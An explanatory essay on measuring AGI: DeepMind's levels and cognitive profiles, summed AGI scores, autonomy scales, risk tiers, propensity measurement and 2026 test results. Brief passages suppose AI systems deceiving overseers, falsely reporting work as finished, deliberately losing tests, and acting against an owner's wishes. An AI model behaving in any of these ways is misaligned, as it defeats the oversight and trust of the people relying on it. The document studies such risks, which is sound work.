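Suppose a system is at the 92nd percentile on nine faculties and at the 30th on learning. Testers also need a set of tasks to give it a level. Assume there are 100 tasks, ten for each faculty, and that the system's percentile is the same on every task within a faculty. Assume too that nearly all adults have the abilities being tested, so it makes little difference whether the system is compared with skilled adults or with all adults.

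| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Level reached on more than half of the tasks | Expert AGI |
| Level reached on at least 90% of the tasks | Expert AGI |
| Level reached on at least 95% of the tasks | Emerging AGI |
| Level of the weakest task (the strict meaning of "floor") | Emerging AGI |
| Cognitive framework | Nine faculties at the 92nd percentile, learning at the 30th |
| Jaggedness index | 0.58 |

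The label "Expert AGI" would lead a company that wanted an assistant it could train on the job to overestimate the system. "Emerging AGI" would lead the company to underestimate it, because the chatbots of 2023 had the same label and were far weaker. The profile avoids both mistakes. But the description of the pattern, "significant cognitive weaknesses", is no more informative on its own than the label, since it applies equally to a system at the 30th percentile on everything.

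The level also depends on how many tasks test each faculty. If 15 of the 100 tasks tested learning, the system would reach the Expert level on only 85 of them, and under the 90% rule it would drop from Expert to Emerging. In the framework, extra learning tasks would make the learning score more precise but give it no more weight in the profile.

The jaggedness index poorly reflects this system's serious weakness. It is 0.58, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, even though Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both of its tests. One low score among ten has little effect on a standard deviation. Even if the system could not learn at all and its z-score for learning were the minimum of −3, the index would be only 1.32. The index would also be 0.58 for a system with the opposite profile, at the 30th percentile on nine faculties and the 92nd on one.

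### Weaknesses inside a faculty

A profile, like a single level, can hide a weakness in one part of a faculty. Each faculty covers many abilities, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine them into one score. The simplest method they mention is to aggregate the results of all the tasks.

Suppose testers measure memory with four equally weighted sets of tasks, each marked out of 100. A system scores 98 for recalling facts, 90 for recalling the order of events, 88 for discarding outdated information, and 4 for remembering to do something later. Its average is 70. If the median adult averages 65, the system is above the median on memory, and a user can't tell from the profile that it will forget almost everything it is asked to do later. Publishing the four scores under the overall one would solve this, though each would then need enough tasks and people to be reliable.

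Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might produce better scores than simple aggregation. This is a statistical method that researchers developed for educational and psychological tests. It uses everyone's answers to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In a common version, the chance that someone with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is:

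*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. If *a* is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so the same two questions measure that person's ability much more precisely. A confusing question that strong and weak test-takers miss equally often has an *a* close to 0 and hardly affects anyone's score, but in a simple average it would count as much as any other question.

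The method also helps when the questions change, as they would in the "living benchmark" that Morris and colleagues proposed. If two versions of a test share enough questions, testers can use those questions to place systems on one scale, even if the systems were given different versions.

It would not automatically reveal the forgotten reminders, however. The usual version assumes that one underlying ability explains all the answers, so it would still give the system a single score for memory. Testers would get a warning, though, because the model would predict that a system so good at recalling facts would pass at least the easy reminder tasks, and they could see that it had failed them. They could then split memory into two abilities. They would also need to check that questions that are hard for people are also hard for AI, because the method assumes that a question's difficulty is the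 same for everyone.

Any scoring method leaves some uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues name three main sources: poor or repetitive tasks, tasks that don't measure the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI systems, which can give very different answers to the same question. Small errors matter more when a conclusion depends on all ten faculties. Suppose a system is above the median on every faculty, but each measurement has a 10% chance of wrongly placing it below. If the errors are independent, the system will appear above the median on all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

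### Above the median on everything

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten faculties can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the people the system beats at reasoning may not be the same people it beats at memory.

If people's scores on the ten faculties were independent, then in a sample of 1,000 adults, a system just above the median on every faculty would outscore only about one person on all ten. Each person would have a 1 in 2 chance of scoring below the median on any one faculty, so the chance of scoring below it on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

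People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that a person is below the median on all ten faculties is 1 in 11. We can model such scores by giving each person eleven independent random numbers from the same normal distribution, one for each faculty and one extra. Each faculty's score is its own number minus the extra number. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5, because half of their variation comes from the extra number they share. The median score is zero, so a person is below the median on all ten faculties exactly when the extra number is the largest of the eleven. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

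The system would beat half of the people on all ten faculties only if the faculties were perfectly correlated, so that each person had the same rank on every one.

| Correlation between faculties | People beaten on all ten by a system just above every median | Percentile needed on every faculty to beat half of the people on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 93rd |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 86th |
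| 1 | 1 in 2 | 50th |

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet measured how closely DeepMind's ten faculties are correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that one general factor usually explains 40–60% of the variation in human intelligence test scores. For ten equally correlated tests, that range corresponds to correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56, and the system would beat between 1 in 23 and 1 in 9 people on all ten.

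The claim about the 99th percentile is much safer. At most 1% of the sample can beat such a system on any one faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on one or more of the ten, however the faculties are correlated. The system therefore matches or beats at least 90% of the sample on all ten, which is close enough to "almost anyone".

By the same calculation, with correlations of 0.5, only 1 person in 11 is above the median on every score. If AGI required this, as Kahn reported, the other 10 in 11 people would fail the test. They would also fit the description of a system with "significant cognitive weaknesses", although most of them would be ordinary people.

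The levels scheme is more forgiving because a system has to reach a level's threshold only on most tasks. In the example with eleven random numbers, a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of faculties from zero to ten. If each faculty counted as one task, 5 people in 11 would be above the median on more than half of the tasks. Only 2 in 11 would be above it on at least nine of the ten, so even the 90% rule that Morris and colleagues mentioned would exclude most people.

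A person who scores above the median on everything is unusually versatile rather than average. That isn't necessarily a reason to lower the standard. A person who is bad at planning can work with someone who is good at it, but a company might want one AI system to do both jobs.

### A single AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues go further than the levels scheme and reduce a system's abilities to one percentage. Each of their ten domains is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The latest totals they have published, for GPT-4 and GPT-5, were still on the website for their paper *A Definition of AGI* in August 2026, although developers had released many newer models by then.

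| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

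These scores are points for passing tasks, not percentiles, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it outscored 57% of people. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the task descriptions and examples, which makes the score much easier to produce than a DeepMind profile but also means two graders may disagree. Full marks represent someone who has mastered every domain, a higher standard than a college degree.

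The total rose by 30 points between the two models, but none of the increase came from storing memories, retrieving them or speed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0 for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia that made it much less useful than its total suggested. They recommend publishing the profile alongside the score. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison is an odd fit with a summed score, in which a strong part makes up for a weak one.

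Others have objected to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything from one session to the next, and doubts that such a system could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe weakness in one domain should count against the whole, and proposes a family of averages that penalize imbalance to different degrees. For scores *x₁* to *x₁₀*, each average has the form:

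*M* = ((*x₁ᵖ* + … + *x₁₀ᵖ*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. When *p* is 0.5, low scores matter more, and GPT-5 gets 49%. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 gets 0% on that measure because one of its scores is zero. Combining the results over a range of values of *p* gives GPT-5 about 24%.

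Penalizing imbalance makes a high total harder to misread, but the harshest versions are very sensitive to small differences near zero. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories would have an ordinary average of 90% and a geometric mean of 0%. GPT-5's geometric mean is also 0%, although this system would be far more capable. If testers found that the system could store 1% of what they asked it to remember, its geometric mean would rise to 63%.

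## Real tasks, autonomy and risk

A level or a profile describes how a system did on tests. A hospital considering the system also wants to know how well it will do the hospital's work, how closely staff will have to supervise it, and what harm it could cause. *Levels of AGI* discusses all three, while the cognitive framework mostly leaves them to other kinds of research.

### Tests of work and tests of abilities

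Morris and colleagues wanted tests that resemble real tasks, a principle they called ecological validity. They warned that many psychological tests, when given to a machine, may neither resemble real tasks nor measure the intended ability. For example, someone who hears nine digits and repeats them backward probably has a good working memory. But a language model that receives the digits as text can consult them while it answers, so the same score may reveal little about its memory or how it would perform in a real job.

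"Levels of AGI" also calls for tests that reflect ordinary use. It describes DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures, and skilled users sold theirs online. Judging a system by ordinary use fits awkwardly with the paper's principle of potential, not deployment, which gives a system credit for what it has demonstrated. The paper's grid lists DALL-E 2 as Expert, so a reader may expect better pictures than an ordinary user would get.

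In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that isolate one faculty, so that testers can diagnose a weakness precisely. Real work usually requires several faculties at once. Someone drawing up a hospital's staff rota has to remember who is on leave, plan around the gaps, and persuade a tired colleague to take a night shift. If a system produces a bad rota, testers can't tell from the result which ability was lacking. But a system that passed separate tests of memory, planning and persuasion might still produce a bad rota.

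Burnell and colleagues therefore want both cognitive tests and end-to-end evaluations, which put a system through a whole job in the setting where people will use it. They write that cognitive tests can't replace end-to-end evaluations, and that anyone deploying a system must test it on the important workflows in that setting. They expect cognitive tests to explain failures and guide improvements, and end-to-end evaluations to inform decisions about use and predict economic effects.

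Even so, they attach predictions about real work to the profiles, and acknowledge that these still need evidence.

### Whether ability scores predict success

The best evidence so far comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method rates how much each question demands of many abilities, rather than looking for questions that isolate one. They wrote 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Of these, 11 cover cognitive abilities, 5 cover areas of knowledge, and 2 cover how unusual and how long a question is. A false-belief story might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and 15 language models then answered the questions.

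A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets about half the questions right. If its ability in logic is 2 and a question demands 4, it will probably fail, however much it knows. Rating the demands made it possible to use questions that required more than one ability, as nearly all of them did. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

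For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

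The forecasts scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, averaged over the models with more weight for the more accurate ones. A score of 0.75 means that they rank one pair in four in the wrong order. A method that used far more computation, training a language model on the text of the questions, also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but only 0.79 on new ones, and it did much worse on new benchmarks. The demand levels seem to capture something about the questions that carries over to unfamiliar material.

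These results support the idea behind DeepMind's framework more than the framework itself. The forecasts are based on each model's record on thousands of questions, not on its percentile among people, so they don't show that beating the median adult predicts anything. Forecasts using only six of the scales were similarly good, so the results also don't show that every ability on the list matters. The forecasts are about benchmark questions, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of these required a system to interact with its surroundings or adapt its decisions, as it would have to in most jobs.

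Forecasting gets harder when a system works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted which programming tasks coding agents would complete. A task's description did not fully convey its difficulty, and the forecasts improved when they also used the existing code, the tests and the correct solution. An employer with a new problem doesn't have the solution, so forecasting would be harder in practice. *PACE* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of replacing expensive agent tests with cheap questions, on the grounds that fixing software requires planning, writing code and checking it, which cheaper tests already measure.

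In an August 2026 follow-up, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six kinds of work what their jobs required. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, chose the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities.

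The researchers then combined a system's abilities into a suitability score for each activity, using a geometric mean weighted by the points. A weakness lowers this mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. Suppose a system's ability is 16 in language and 4 in social cognition. For an activity that depends 75% on language and 25% on social cognition, its score is 16^0.75 × 4^0.25, or about 11.3. With the weights reversed, the score is about 5.7.

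Such a score can show which activities are worth trying the system on first, but it isn't a probability of success. It doesn't measure whether the system's ability is high enough for the work, so one system will rank first even for an activity that none of them can do. Prunty and colleagues say their method doesn't replace piloting the system. They compare it to an aptitude test, which helps an employer choose whom to interview but doesn't remove the need for a probationary period.

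Their work also revealed a practical problem for DeepMind's list of faculties. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two categories because the models' ratings differed too much. One covered attention and self-restraint, and the other covered remembering to do something later. DeepMind treats attention as a faculty in its own right. Human raters might agree more, but an attention score can't help predict who will do a task well until someone can say how much attention the task needs. The researchers also merged the remaining 16 abilities into eight, because questions that demanded a lot of one ability tended to demand a lot of others.

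### The six autonomy levels

How well a system works in practice also depends on how much people leave to it, which Morris and colleagues describe with six autonomy levels. They say which kinds of AI are likely to "unlock" each level, meaning that people could successfully use AI that way and would probably adopt it.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Likely to be unlocked by | Examples of new risks |
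|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable | None |
| 1: AI as a Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Translating a sign with an app | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarizing a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
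| 3: AI as a Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human; rapid social change |
| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does smaller parts | Using AI to make scientific discoveries | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs; widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI works on its own | A personal assistant that acts independently | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend); concentration of power |

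For some autonomy levels, *Levels of AGI* also lists a weaker kind of AI that might be enough, such as Emerging AGI for the Collaborator level. None of these pairings comes from an experiment.

A general system can unlock an autonomy level with a lower overall rating than a narrow system needs. For example, an Emerging AGI can be a Consultant, while a narrow system probably has to be Expert. Morris and colleagues explain that a general system's performance varies between tasks, so an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at the task it is given. Its performance on that task therefore matters more than its overall level.

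A more capable system gives people more choices about autonomy, but Morris and colleagues emphasize that it doesn't determine which one they make. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, people would still drive in lessons and driving tests, and some would drive for fun. A person might also have to take over when bad weather interfered with the sensors. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and never let it act alone, or let it act alone only for some purposes.

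"Levels of AGI" adds that the top three autonomy levels may work well only if the system knows when to ask for help and understands the people it works with. For Level 5, the paper also assumes that the system can act in line with people's wishes without constant oversight. This makes the level hard to apply. An assistant that empties its owner's bank account against their wishes acts without supervision but doesn't meet that assumption, even though the paper lists misalignment as a Level 5 risk. For a safety rule, it would make more sense to define the level by the lack of supervision alone.

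The 2026 framework has no autonomy scale. A system's cognitive profile could help someone decide how much to delegate to it, since a low metacognition score would be a reason to supervise it closely. But Burnell and colleagues don't say what score would justify less supervision.

### Autonomy as a choice

*Defining AI Agents* compares the 2023 autonomy levels, which describe the AI's role, with a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that runs from doing a single automated task to doing all tasks without oversight. Their scale mixes autonomy with generality, so a program that ran one factory machine for years without supervision would be at the bottom.

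*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) focuses on what the user does. It illustrates five levels with one agent, keeping the model, tools, surroundings and request the same and changing only how much the user takes part. This shows that developers choose how much autonomy a system has. They can give a weak system a great deal of it, so "unlocked" in the 2023 table is a forecast of what will work, not a limit on what people can try.

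An organization can also set its own limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes an "Allowed Autonomy Level", which depends on how much accountability the organization is willing to accept for a system's actions. The five levels are informally named for the person's role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". A bank might have an agent that can approve loans by itself but let it only prepare applications for a member of staff. If the bank later got a better agent, the permission would stay the same until someone changed it.

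### Which risks belong to which level

Morris and colleagues connect risk to the performance levels as well as to autonomy:

- Below Expert AGI, they expect most risks to come from people misusing AI, deliberately or by accident. Emerging and Competent AGI may also do tasks incorrectly.
- At Expert AGI, mistakes become less of a problem, but AI can replace workers in more and more industries.
- At Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, extreme risks become most likely. A system that outperforms the people in charge of it might deceive them to pursue the wrong goal.

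"Levels of AGI" also warns that if systems pass from one level to the next faster than laws and diplomacy can adapt, the first country to build a superintelligence might gain a large military advantage.

Linking risks to levels is a useful way to think about how the main dangers might change, but a general system's level depends on how well it does most tasks, while a danger may depend on only a few. Morris and colleagues themselves give the example of a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it is good at ethical reasoning. Such a system could still be an Emerging AGI overall, and the scheme would then associate it with clumsy mistakes rather than chemical weapons.

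Morris and colleagues lean toward including skills such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry in an AGI benchmark, since most of them also have good uses. They want testers to run such tests in isolated settings, and they recognize that a public test could help someone train a system to be dangerous. They also point to the AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which in its first version sorted systems by risk and set safety measures for each category. They suggest that adding tests for the abilities in that policy would link the AGI levels to specific dangers.

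*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risk increases as users give an agent less input and developers write less of the code that controls what it does. The 2023 paper is compatible with part of this argument, because it recommends judging risk from a system's capabilities and autonomy together. But Morris and colleagues don't rule out full autonomy; they think people should choose it only where it is appropriate.

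### A safety plan for Exceptional AGI

DeepMind used its levels in April 2025, when Shah and colleagues wrote their safety plan with Exceptional AGI in mind. They chose that level "for illustrative purposes" and explain that severe risks begin at different levels because different harms require different capabilities.

The choice of level still affected the plan, because a person checking an Exceptional AGI's work will often be less capable than the system. Shah and colleagues therefore don't rely on people alone to catch its mistakes or lies. One of their ideas is to have two copies of a system point out flaws in each other's answers, so that a human judge can spot errors they would otherwise miss. A plan for Competent AGI might have relied more on human experts.

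The level also helped them decide what to leave out. The plan covers systems that hold conversations, act as agents and contribute to some kinds of AI self-improvement, but not goal drift, in which a system's goals change over time. They think they can deal with more powerful systems later, because they don't expect AI to become far more capable without a similarly large increase in computing power or research effort. If that assumption is wrong, a system could exceed the level they planned for before they had a plan for the next one.

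Shah and colleagues sort harms by cause instead of by level. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something harmful that its developer didn't intend. The other two categories are mistakes, in which the system causes harm unknowingly, and "structural" harms, which arise from the way many people, organizations or AI systems interact. Their plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and think preventing structural harms often requires new institutions that a developer can't create alone.

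DeepMind tests whether a model has particular dangerous capabilities, such as those that would help someone attack critical infrastructure. If it does, the company adds protections against theft and misuse. Reaching the Exceptional level of AGI does not trigger any safety measure against misuse, and a model could need these protections long before it reached that level.

### What a system tends to do

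A capability test shows what a system can do if it tries, whereas propensities are what it tends to do, such as take risks, flatter users or admit ignorance. Burnell and colleagues write that propensities will significantly affect how safe and reliable a system is, and that studying them will be critical for deployment decisions and governance. But they consider a full account of propensities beyond the scope of their paper, so the profile doesn't include them.

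This matters most for social cognition, because the taxonomy lists deception and persuasion among its social skills, next to cooperation and negotiation. Burnell and colleagues note that either could be "a harmful capability depending on the context". Including both is reasonable, since a framework for human cognition would be incomplete without abilities that people use. But a system that gets better at deceiving people scores higher on social cognition, and a buyer who sees only the profile may think it has become more considerate.

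Two systems that are equally good at deception could have identical cognitive profiles even if one bluffs only when a user asks it to play poker and the other also tells users that it has finished work it never started. Nobody would want the second as an assistant. A system that refuses to deceive anyone may fail a deception test, and its low score will look like a lack of ability, but someone who got around the refusal could find that it deceives very well.

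Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, which the DeepMind paper cites, proposed a way to measure propensities. More of a capability normally helps, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. An assistant that is too bold invents answers to questions it can't answer, and one that is too cautious withholds answers it knows. The researchers therefore gave each question an ideal range, from *l* to *u*. The chance that a system with propensity *θ* succeeds is:

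*P* = *A* × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*a*(*u* − *θ*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The first *σ* term is the curve that item response theory uses for a capability, and it rises as *θ* increases. The second falls, so their product has a peak. *A* sets the height of the peak to 1, and *a* controls the steepness of the sides, which is greater for narrower ranges. For a question with an ideal range from −1 to 1 and a basic steepness of 1, adjusted as in the paper, a system at *θ* = 0 is certain to succeed. Its chance of success falls to 57% at *θ* = ±1 and 7% at *θ* = ±2.

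The researchers compared forecasts that used only the capabilities a question demanded with forecasts that also used its ideal ranges for three propensities, covering 12 models and six existing benchmarks. The extra information made no significant difference when the forecasts were trained on questions from the same benchmark. On a benchmark not used in training, it raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved the forecasts for 10 of the 12 models.

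That gain is small, about two more correctly ranked pairs in every 100. But the test items were mostly exam questions and puzzles, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when systems work for a long time or deal with people. A propensity can also matter without affecting many scores. If an assistant lied about its work once in 1,000 jobs, its average accuracy would hardly change, but a hospital might refuse to use it.

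Propensities are also easy to change. The researchers instructed models to lean toward one extreme or the other, such as seeking or avoiding risks, and most models reliably did so. A developer could therefore change a system's behavior after a safety test by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions, without making it more capable. This is a good reason to report propensities separately from capabilities, and to test them again whenever the instructions change.

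### What a regulator could use

There is a strong case for separating capability from autonomy in law as well. Suppose one hospital uses a model to draft letters that doctors check, and another lets the same model change prescriptions without review. The model has the same level and profile in both hospitals, but in the second it could harm many patients before anyone noticed. A rule about autonomy can treat the two hospitals differently. It also puts some of the responsibility on the hospital, which can quickly withdraw the model's permission to change prescriptions.

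Limits on autonomy do much less to prevent misuse. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need only good advice, which a system can give as a Consultant. For that kind of harm, a regulator has to know what the system can do, however closely its owner supervises it.

Named levels seem to give regulators a simple way to set rules. For example, a law could require an outside inspection of every Exceptional AGI, and companies would know about the requirement years before they built one. Morris and colleagues hoped that shared definitions would help regulators set clear criteria in this way, but the cognitive framework doesn't provide a threshold for them to use.

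But the regulator loses less than it seems, because a company and an inspector could disagree about a system's level until someone settles what "most tasks" means. The law would also fail to cover a system that was Exceptional at biochemistry but Emerging at nearly everything else. A profile might not reveal that strength either, because medical and scientific knowledge are only small parts of the memory score.

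Rules for dangerous systems would work better with thresholds for specific abilities, like the ones DeepMind uses against misuse, and limits on what each system may do unsupervised. A general level would still be useful for deciding what to prepare for. For example, a regulator could require every developer to explain in advance how it would supervise a system that was better than its own staff at most of their work.

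## What the two schemes say about the AI of 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can work directly inside software instead of only telling a person what to do next. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the start of "the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA posted "AGI has arrived". Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. According to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips, with another 400,000 to come.

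Neither Huang nor Brockman said what they meant by AGI, and their critics didn't agree on a definition. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, who doubted that Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities". Walsh expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that the claims didn't fit OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work. Failing at one task that an eight-year-old can do would disprove a claim to match all human abilities, but not a claim to match most of them.

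Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus preferred to judge AGI by ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, with completion of eight counting as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that Marcus had also helped develop the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues use, and argues that several of the ten tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

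### Astra's test results

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing's day. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the older tests, Turing's own and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

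AGI Society includes the levels scheme among the more recent frameworks, but the scores it collected aren't enough to determine Astra's level. OpenAI reported that Astra passed 97.6% of the tasks in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% of those in AutomationBench. Without skilled adults' scores on both tests, these percentages don't even show which test Astra does better on relative to people.

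The ARC-AGI-3 result does include a human comparison. The test puts a system in unfamiliar games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts the actions a system takes as well as the levels it completes, because a system that needs fewer actions has learned more from each one. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it learns quickly in a new setting, although ARC Prize warns against treating mastery of the games as proof of AGI.

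Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% overall on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software that connected it to the games. The lower score comes from a standard setup that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. The higher one comes from an adapter that preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next. By December, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

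Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system as people use it, which supports using the higher score if reasoning is normally preserved for OpenAI's customers. The lower score is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. In a cognitive profile, Astra could look weak or strong at learning depending on which score is used.

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. AGI Society therefore treats the result as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of what Astra can do alone. Neither of DeepMind's schemes has a way to combine the achievements of separate systems, nor should it, since a customer who buys one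 system doesn't get the abilities of the other.

### New tests from the Kaggle competition

None of the results above isolates attention, metacognition or social cognition. DeepMind's Kaggle competition was meant to fill such gaps and had a separate track for each of five faculties. Entrants built their tests on Kaggle's Community Benchmarks platform and tried them on some leading models. When DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it promised results on 1 June.

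Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize in the executive functions track. The games have few choices and an obvious winning strategy, so a loss points to a particular weakness in the model rather than the difficulty of the game (blog post by co-creator zxsimon, *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*).

In one group of games, the player can either gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to change plans. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five in-game days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then added "I must finish what I started" and kept building. A person who did this would show poor cognitive flexibility, one of the abilities DeepMind lists under executive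 functions.

In the other group, two teams of three creatures battle, and the player has to discover which types beat which. In one game, the model Qwen3-30B found the best match on its third turn but kept trying its other creatures to confirm that they were worse. It settled on the best match around turn 13, just as the game reversed the strengths. It then made a series of bad trades instead of exploring again.

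Turn Bench has eight kinds of game with 100 scenarios each, which is enough to compare models. But its human baseline was five people, who all found the battles quite trivial. Five people are far too few to calculate percentiles, and if nearly everyone wins, the test can't distinguish an average planner from an excellent one. The test would need a large sample of adults and some harder games before DeepMind could use it in a profile.

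zxsimon has doubts of a different kind. A model might play badly because of the way the instructions are worded, or even lose on purpose, so a score reflects both its ability and how well the test draws that ability out. Nor is there evidence that success in these games carries over to real work. zxsimon thinks a good test should either closely match the way people will use a system or give stable results when the wording and setting change, and admits that Turn Bench does neither.

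The team also entered the metacognition track. To test metacognition, zxsimon suggests having a model bet on its answers instead of asking how confident it is. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3, and declining to answer wins and loses nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected winnings from answering are *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. A model that maximizes its expected winnings therefore answers only if it is more than 75% confident, whatever confidence it reports. Changing the stakes narrows the estimate. The method assumes that the model bets rationally and neither seeks nor avoids risk, so a reckless model would look overconfident.

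### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing Walsh's prediction about trivial mistakes. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

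Kelly and Burnell, who announced the cognitive framework together, are both authors, and each question targets a single narrow skill, much as the framework recommends. But the researchers built the exam's categories from AI mistakes rather than from the ten faculties. They collected mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit, added others from public lists and elementary reasoning exams, and sorted them by the skill involved. The exam therefore provides evidence about weak spots but isn't part of a cognitive profile.

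The 544 questions form 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variations, which change details such as the wording, objects or layout (Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To get credit for a family under the exam's main measure, a model has to be consistently right across the variations and repeated attempts.

| Measure | Five best models |
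|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Families a model can solve when it gets several attempts | 100% |
| Families a model solves consistently | 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8% |

Faisal identifies the model at 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra. Weaker models were much less consistent. Each of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could solve at least 98.5% of the families given several attempts, but the worst solved only 18.6% consistently.

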